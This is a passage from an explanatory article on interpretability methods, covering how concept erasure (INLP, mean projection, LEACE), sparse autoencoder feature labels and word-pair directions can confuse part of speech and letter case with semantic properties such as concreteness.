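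A classifier that detected contradictions between sentences without relying on negation words such as *never* also dropped to chance accuracy, except on a dataset in which contradiction and negation were unrelated. Amnesic probing would have led to the wrong conclusion that these classifiers relied on the properties INLP was meant to remove. Removing random directions doesn't expose the error, because random directions are unlikely to overlap much with the property the classifiers do use.

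Kumar and colleagues kept their classifiers fixed in these experiments. A study of word meaning would train a new probe after the erasure, and that probe could adapt to properties that had been mixed together but could not recover any that were missing.

Methods based on averages can also mix properties. In the two-number example, mean projection changes the first number from 1 to 0.50 for the average concrete noun and to 1.21 for other concrete words. A fixed classifier that used only concreteness would then also respond to part of speech. This happens because being a noun and being concrete are correlated in the word list, so calculating the erasure from a balanced list would prevent it.

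However, INLP does far more damage than mean projection or LEACE. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the part-of-speech experiments on BERT with all three methods. The table shows how often BERT predicted the visible word correctly after each type of erasure. Before any erasure, it was correct 94.1% of the time.

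| | Directions removed | Part of speech removed | Random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **12 broad tags** | | | |
| INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
| LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| **45 finer tags** | | | |
| INLP | 765 | 14.6% | 4.9% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| LEACE | 45 | 71.0% | 94.0% |

For the finer tags, INLP removed 765 directions from vectors of 768 numbers, and removing random directions did even more harm, so this result doesn't show whether BERT uses part of speech. Removing part of speech with mean projection or LEACE did much more harm than removing random directions, so BERT does seem to use part of speech when it predicts words. But with the broad tags, the loss was 4 to 7 points, compared with the 32 that Elazar and colleagues had found.

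The two methods based on averages hid part of speech about as well as INLP. After LEACE, a new probe identified 25.9% of the broad tags, below the 31.8% expected from always guessing the most common tag. For the finer tags, it identified 16.3%, slightly above the 13.2% expected from the same guessing strategy. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues recommend trying mean projection first because it is simpler, but warn that a few extreme vectors can distort the averages.

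### Telling "a walk" from "to walk"

All these methods look for directions that separate nouns from verbs in general. *Everyone Was Right* tested whether the difference between a word's noun and verb uses is the same for every word. The study used 78 word forms, such as *walk*, that occurred at least ten times as a noun and ten times as a verb in a collection of English texts. It counted each inflection as a separate word, so the noun and verb uses always had the same spelling apart from capitals.

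For each word $i$ and class $c$, the researchers averaged the vectors of all its occurrences. They then split this average, $M(i,c)$, into an overall average $\mu$ and the three parts described earlier:

$$M(i,c)=\mu+\alpha(i)+\beta(c)+\gamma(i,c).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the word's own component, $\beta$ is the component shared by the class, and $\gamma$ is the component specific to the combination of word and class, such as *walk* as a verb. They estimated the components from two separate halves of the occurrences so that chance differences between sentences would not inflate the components' sizes.

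At the deepest layer of the six models, the part shared by a whole class made up 5% to 10% of what was left after setting aside the overall average, while the part specific to a word and class made up 10% to 24%. Most of the difference between *walk* as a noun and *walk* as a verb was therefore specific to that word rather than common to nouns and verbs in general.

The researchers then tested whether the specific part reveals part of speech, using the largest model in each of two families:

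1. They calculated the difference between the average verb use and the average noun use over all the words.
2. They removed this shared direction from every occurrence.
3. For each word separately, they trained a linear probe to tell its noun uses from its verb uses and tested it on other occurrences. The word's own part is the same in both kinds of use, so it couldn't help.
4. They averaged the accuracies over the words.

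The probes told noun uses from verb uses 90% of the time in a model trained on the kind of language available to children, and 94% of the time in Pythia 1.4B. When the researchers shuffled the noun and verb labels within each word, accuracy was 51% and 50%. They repeated the experiment with 49 nouns used as both subjects and objects, and the probes told these uses apart 80% and 84% of the time.

Some of this accuracy may come from the preceding words, since a noun often follows *the* and a verb often follows *to*. The researchers could predict at most 21% of the specific part from the vector of the preceding token. But they tested this on averages over many sentences, whereas the probes classified single occurrences, whose vectors contain much more information about the particular sentence. Training the same probes on the preceding token alone would show how accurate they can be from context.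 Wherever the accuracy comes from, the probes could still easily identify part of speech after the shared direction was removed.

This is consistent with the theorem by Belrose and colleagues, which covers a single linear probe for all the words but not separate probes for individual words. Removing the shared direction makes the average noun use and the average verb use equal, so no single linear probe can do better than guessing. Suppose that, along some direction, the verb uses of *walk* are at 1 and its noun uses at −1, while the verb uses of *book* are at −1 and its noun uses at 1. If all four kinds of use are equally common, the noun uses and the verb uses both average 0. A single linear probe for both words can then do no better than guessing, but a separate probe for each word can classify every use correctly.

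Whether the remaining information matters depends on the semantic label. A linear concreteness probe with one vector per word applies the same weights to every word, so after the erasure its average prediction is the same for nouns and verbs, at least on the words used to calculate the erasure. Subtracting one "verb direction" is therefore enough to stop the probe from rating nouns higher just because they are nouns. The subtraction also does little harm to the rest of the vector, since over 99% of the words' own parts lay outside that direction.

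Subtracting a verb direction isn't enough to control for part of speech when probing for word senses. A probe that separates the senses of *book* can still detect whether the word is a noun or a verb, and the sense "reserve" occurs only as a verb. Erasing part of speech separately for each word would over-control, because it would also remove that sense. Comparing senses with the same part of speech, such as the noun senses of *bank*, avoids the problem.

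A non-linear probe can also use differences other than those in averages. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?*, compressed word vectors that had a separate entry for each part of speech. Giving each part of speech its own set of directions preserved similarities between verbs and between adjectives better than using one shared set. If nouns and verbs vary in different directions, a non-linear probe may be able to tell them apart even when their averages are equal.

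### Testing meaning after the erasure

Few studies have erased grammatical information from a model's representations and then tested how much word meaning remains. The closest is *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025), which used LEACE to remove syntactic features from a translation model. To check for other damage, the researchers tested how well the representations supported word-by-word translation of content words from English into Japanese. Performance dropped only slightly. This result is encouraging, but the test is easy because a probe can translate a word by recognising which word it is. Predicting the concreteness of words the probe wasn't trained on requires information that different words share, and that information may be more closely tied to part of speech.

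*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) took vectors for whole sentences and removed the direction of the average vector for sentences with either the same meaning or the same structure. Removing the meaning direction hardly changed how similar two sentences with the same structure were, but removing the structure direction had a larger effect on the similarity between paraphrases. One explanation in the paper is that sentence structure includes information that also matters for meaning, such as where each noun stands in relation to a verb. Single words have less structure to lose, so the effect on a concreteness probe could be smaller.

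Neither study tested a label such as concreteness or valence, and nobody seems to have erased letter case before testing a semantic probe. Case should be the easier property to isolate, because a researcher can write the same word both ways in the same sentence. For $N$ words, the average difference is

$$w_{\text{case}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[h(\text{capitalised }i,s_i)-h(\text{lower-case }i,s_i)\bigr],$$

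where $s_i$ is the sentence for word $i$. Every word appears in both forms, so capitals no longer go with being a name, and the direction shouldn't lean towards "person" or "place" as it would if the researcher compared names with common nouns. Kumar and colleagues also suggest working with pairs of texts that differ only in the unwanted property. The words should exclude cases such as *Turkey*, where the capital changes the meaning.

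One average direction may not fit every word, because a change of case splits some words into more tokens but not others. Testing each word separately, as *Everyone Was Right* did for nouns and verbs, would show in which words a probe can still detect the capital, and so where the erasure has failed.

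## Naming single features and directions

Researchers sometimes name a single direction or component of a model's representations after the words associated with it. The same confounds that affect a probe's score can make these names misleading. A component active on *privacy*, *equality* and *morality* may respond to abstract ideas, to nouns or to words ending in *y*.

### How features get their names

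A sparse autoencoder is a small network that splits a representation into many components, or features, most of which are zero for any given token. Anthropic researchers describe one for their Claude 3 Sonnet model in the Transformer Circuits Thread. An encoder turns the representation $h$ into a much longer list of features $f$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $h$ from them:

$$f=\operatorname{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat h=b_d+\sum_j f_j d_j .$$

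ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The number $f_j$ is the activation of feature $j$, and $d_j$ is its direction. In a common version, training minimises

$$\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_j f_j .$$

The first term favours an accurate copy of $h$, and the second favours keeping most features at zero. Training uses no labels, so the features come without names. A person or a language model then reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a description.

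The website Neuronpedia collects descriptions of model features. OpenAI's o4-mini described one feature of Google's Gemma 3 12B as active on "abstract thematic nouns" and not on concrete objects or people. This label combines a part of speech with a meaning, and the examples that activate the feature most strongly can't show on their own whether it depends on both. The description of a feature in the much smaller Gemma 3 270M is just "prepared for, castle, man, 0", and Neuronpedia lists no score for how well it fits.

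### Automatic tests

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, checked labels more systematically. They studied neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, and wrote several hundred automatic tests for properties such as full capitals, digits, part of speech and verb form. For each neuron and property, they calculated

$$1-\frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=0)+\beta\,\sigma^2(v\mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)},$$

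where $v$ is the neuron's activation, $y$ is 1 for tokens with the property and 0 for the rest, $\beta$ is the share of tokens with the property, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. The result is the share of the neuron's variance that the property explains.

The same formula works for sparse autoencoder features. Suppose a feature is equally active on all 200 abstract nouns in the 1,000-word example and inactive on everything else. "Noun" explains 17% of its variance and "abstract" explains 25%, so a researcher testing only these two labels would choose "abstract", even though the feature is inactive on 300 of the 500 abstract words. "Abstract noun" explains 100%, so combinations are worth testing as well as single properties.

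Gurnee and colleagues focused on the 1% to 5% of neurons that had close counterparts in copies of the model trained from different random starting points. The most common type responded to one word or part of a word, and some of these neurons responded differently when the word had a capital or a leading space. Other neurons responded to plurals, to verb forms or to a comma in the previous token, and 18 of the 26 letters had their own neuron. Neurons for topics, such as places in Canada, were harder to test because software can't easily label every token by meaning. Concreteness is an exception because researchers could use the existing ratings as labels.

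### Twenty words in Gemma 3 270M

CharlesL, an independent researcher, compared features for abstract and concrete words in the 2026 forum post *Abstract/Concrete Axis*. The post used ten abstract terms, such as *censorship* and *privacy*, and ten concrete ones, such as *limestone* and *volcano*. Each term appeared in five sentence frames. The original frame had different wording for the two groups, such as "A nuance of the debate over immigration policy is" for an abstract term and "One of the components of limestone is" for a concrete one. The other four frames, such as "Tell me about limestone", had the same wording for both groups.

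In the post, the overlap between the two sets of active features is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one.

| Input | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Original frame, worded differently for each side | 0.059 |
| Four shared frames | about 0.17 to 0.24 |
| The word alone | 0.154 |
| About 280 Wikipedia sentences | 0.325 |

The overlap was about three times as large when both sides had the same frame, so the surrounding wording caused much of the original separation. The Wikipedia figure is hard to compare with the others, because more varied sentences activate more features and the post read the features from a different position in the sentence. It would also help to know the overlap between two groups of concrete words, because any two groups of ten words will activate somewhat different features, whatever the words mean.

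In the post's next analysis, a feature favoured the concrete or the abstract words if its average activation on them was at least twice as high as on the other group and above a minimum level. In at least four of the five frames, 57 features favoured the concrete words, including 33 that did so in all five. For the abstract words, the counts were 18 and 4.

About 30% of these stable features seemed to be accidents of the word list. One had a label for the letter *m*, which occurs in several of the concrete words. Many of the others had labels for topics such as blood, minerals and astronomy. A feature for minerals should be active on *limestone* and *granite* but not on *carrot*, so "concrete" is too broad a name for it.

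The words the post mentions are all nouns, and capitalisation depended on the frame, so neither part of speech nor letter case is likely to explain the stable features. Word endings are more of a concern, because *censorship*, *governance*, *privacy* and *inequality* all have a suffix, while *limestone*, *volcano*, *blood* and *granite* have none.

Twenty words are too few to rule out such accidents. Suppose a feature is equally active on four of the twenty words for a reason unrelated to concreteness. There is a 58% chance that at least three of those four are on the same side, which passes the two-to-one test if the activation is strong enough. With 200 words on each side and a feature active on 80 of the 400, the chance of a split that uneven is below 0.1%. Adding frames doesn't help, because the five frames produced 100 prompts from the same twenty words, and *limestone* contains an *m*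 in every frame.

All 75 stable features were also active somewhere in the Wikipedia sentences. This is weak support, because those sentences contained the same twenty words and the post did not check whether the features still favoured the same side. *Distinguishing Concreteness Differences in LLM Representations* used a stronger design for its probes of Gemma 3 and Qwen3. It used human ratings to compare words at the two ends of the scale, then words with more similar ratings. The same approach could show whether a feature follows the whole scale or only separates extreme cases.

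### Parts of speech in sparse autoencoder features

If each part of speech had its own feature, researchers could easily check whether a supposed "abstract" feature was really the noun feature. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, looked for such features in Llama-3-8B. They used a sparse autoencoder with 131,072 features on one of the model's last layers, and a collection of English texts in which every word has one of 17 part-of-speech tags:

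1. They trained a linear classifier for each tag to separate its words from all others, with a penalty that set most of the weights to zero.
2. They ranked the features by how strongly they counted in favour of the tag.
3. They went down the ranking until at least one of the chosen features was active on 95% of the tag's words.
4. They combined the chosen features for all 17 tags and trained a new classifier on them alone.

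| Part of speech | Features with a non-zero weight | Features needed to cover 95% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Noun | 10,043 | 34 |
| Verb | 7,404 | 52 |
| Adjective | 8,877 | 81 |
| Proper noun | 5,252 | 60 |
| Determiner | 2,647 | 11 |
| Coordinating conjunction | 645 | 4 |

The combined set had only 498 features, and the new classifier was right for 87% to 89% of words. Part of speech therefore takes up a small share of the features, but most classes need dozens of them. Conjunctions and determiners need fewer, probably because they include few distinct words. A feature that responds only to *the* covers many determiners without representing the class. Bondielli and colleagues caution that the group sizes mainly reflect how varied the words in each class are.

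As a control, each distinct word was given a random tag. Accuracy fell from 88% to 54%, and macro F1 from 0.78 to 0.42, so memorising individual words can't account for the whole score. (The paper's text gives the first macro F1 as 0.97, but its results table has 0.78, which fits the gap it reports.) But a probe on Llama's starting vectors, which don't depend on the sentence, also reached 88% accuracy and a macro F1 of 0.78. The chosen features may therefore mostly reflect a word's usual part of speech instead of its role in a particular sentence. Testing them on words such as *drink*, which can be a noun or a verb, would help settle this.

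The groups also overlapped. On new text, at least one noun feature was active on 95% of nouns, but on average, features from nearly two of the other sixteen groups were active on them too. In simple sentences such as *I see the dog*, the groups detected 94% of the correct tags, but only 19% of the tags they indicated were correct.

Some features active on *I* in these sentences were responding to its position at the start of the sentence. When Bondielli and colleagues put *1.* in front of the sentence, the activity moved from *I* to the number. Pronouns often come first in a sentence, which may be why these features looked like pronoun features.

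These results make it harder to rule out grammar as an explanation for a semantic label. A feature that is inactive on most nouns can still be one of the dozens that together encode the noun class. If the nouns it is active on are mostly abstract, a researcher could easily label it a feature for abstract meaning.

### Directions from word pairs

A researcher can also construct a direction, for example by subtracting the average vector of a list of abstract words from that of a list of concrete words. If the lists contain different shares of nouns, the direction will also reflect part of speech. In the earlier example, each word has two numbers, the first for concreteness and the second for being a noun. The average concrete word is at (1, 0.6) and the average abstract word is at (−1, −0.2), so the direction is (2, 0.8). Abstract nouns then score −1.2 on average and other abstract words −2.8,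 although they are equally abstract. Pairing each concrete word with an abstract word of the same part of speech, such as *hammer* with *justice*, would give the direction (2, 0), which has no part-of-speech component.

Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, built directions for 28 scales from pairs of opposites such as *kind* and *cruel*. With ten pairs per scale, the direction was

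$$d=\frac1{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{a_j^+-a_j^-}{\lVert a_j^+-a_j^-\rVert},$$

where $a_j^+$ and $a_j^-$ are the starting vectors of the two words in pair $j$. *Kind* and *cruel* are both lower-case adjectives, so the subtraction removes much of what the vectors share, including part of speech and letter case. The match is not perfect, because *kind* is also a noun, as in *a kind of bird*, and its single starting vector has to serve for both uses. Pairs such as *kind* and *unkind* would put the same prefix on one side every time, so the direction could end up detecting *un-*.

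Kozlowski and colleagues tested the directions on 301 words that people had rated on the same scales. In three Gemma 3 models, the correlations between a word's position along a direction and its ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. Each pair of opposites was matched, but the rated words included both nouns such as *thief* and adjectives such as *graceful*. Differences between parts of speech could therefore have raised or lowered the correlations, and the researchers give no separate figures for nouns and adjectives.

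Matched pairs also don't separate one meaning from another. When Kozlowski and colleagues moved the vector for *winter* towards "beautiful", the model also became more likely to call winter kind. These side effects were larger between scales with more similar directions, and reached about 10 percentage points in the smallest model.

### Separate directions for capitals and meaning

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* why word pairs can work better than a probe. If the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French could learn to detect men as well. Pairs such as *king* and *roi* (French for king) keep the gender the same, so the difference between them shouldn't include gender.

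They used the vectors with which a model predicts the next token. If $\lambda(x)$ is the representation of the text so far and $\gamma(y)$ is the output vector of token $y$, then

$$\log\frac{P(\textit{queen}\mid x)}{P(\textit{king}\mid x)}=\lambda(x)\cdot\bigl[\gamma(\textit{queen})-\gamma(\textit{king})\bigr].$$

The difference between two words' output vectors is the direction that determines which of the two the model scores higher. Park and colleagues averaged such differences for 27 properties in LLaMA-2 7B, using 11 pairs for gender, such as *actor* and *actress*, and 34 for capitalisation, such as *always* and *Always*. For nearly every property, the difference within one pair aligned with the average of the other pairs' differences much more closely than differences between random words did.

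They then added these directions to the representations of phrases such as "Long live the". The gender direction made *queen* more likely relative to *king*, but did not change the relative likelihood of *King* and *king*. The capitalisation direction changed the relative likelihood of *King* and *king*, but not that of *queen* and *king*.

This is weaker evidence of separate directions than it seems. By the formula above, adding a direction $d$ changes the balance between *King* and *king* by $d\cdot[\gamma(\textit{King})-\gamma(\textit{king})]$, which is zero whenever $d$ is perpendicular to the difference between the two word vectors. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that nearly perpendicular directions arise trivially in high-dimensional spaces. In LLaMA-2's 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.016. The agreement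 between different word pairs for the same property is more convincing evidence.

A pair of words controls only for the properties that both words share. Park and colleagues' language pairs include *April* and *avril*, and *ami* and *Freund* (French and German for friend), which differ in capitalisation as well as language. The capitalisation direction overlapped with most of the language directions, and Park and colleagues suggest that the languages' different rules for capitals may be the reason. In their pairs of things and colours, such as *ant* and *black*, the first word is a noun and the second is usually an adjective.

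Some meanings have no natural opposite to pair with. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, give the example of whether a text is about an animal. A researcher could match each animal name with another lower-case noun of similar frequency, but the two words would also differ in many other ways, and averaging out those differences would take many pairs.

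### A two-way test for a label

Researchers can check a proposed label by changing meaning and form separately, using words that played no part in choosing the feature or direction:

1. Change the meaning while keeping part of speech and letter case fixed. For concreteness, compare *hammer* with *justice*, then repeat the comparison with lower-case verbs and adjectives.
2. Change part of speech and letter case while keeping the meaning as similar as possible. Compare *hammer* with *Hammer* in the same sentence, and "they arrived" with "their arrival".

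| Changes with meaning | Changes with form | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Concrete |
| No | Yes | Noun, or capitalised word |
| Yes | Yes | A combination, such as concrete noun |
| No | No | Something else, such as the letter *m* |

*One Language, Two Scripts* used Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. The two versions of a sentence share no tokens, but they activated highly overlapping features in Gemma models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Many features therefore don't depend on spelling. But the two versions have the same grammar and meaning, so the overlap could come from either.

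*An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability* compared matched texts in GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 9B. The most specialised features followed syntax more than meaning, but the representations as a whole grouped texts by meaning, so semantic labels for single features need particularly careful checking.

Testing on new words matters because there are so many features to choose from. If 1% of irrelevant features pass a test by chance, about 160 of 16,000 will pass. Few of those would pass again on a list of different words.

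The second step works better for letter case than for part of speech. *Hammer* and *hammer* can mean exactly the same thing, although both forms should be single tokens. *Arrived* and *arrival* differ slightly in meaning as well as in their endings, and pairs with the same spelling, such as *a book* and *to book*, can differ even more in meaning. A semantic label can therefore still fit if activation changes slightly between the noun and the verb, as long as it changes much more between *hammer* and *justice*.
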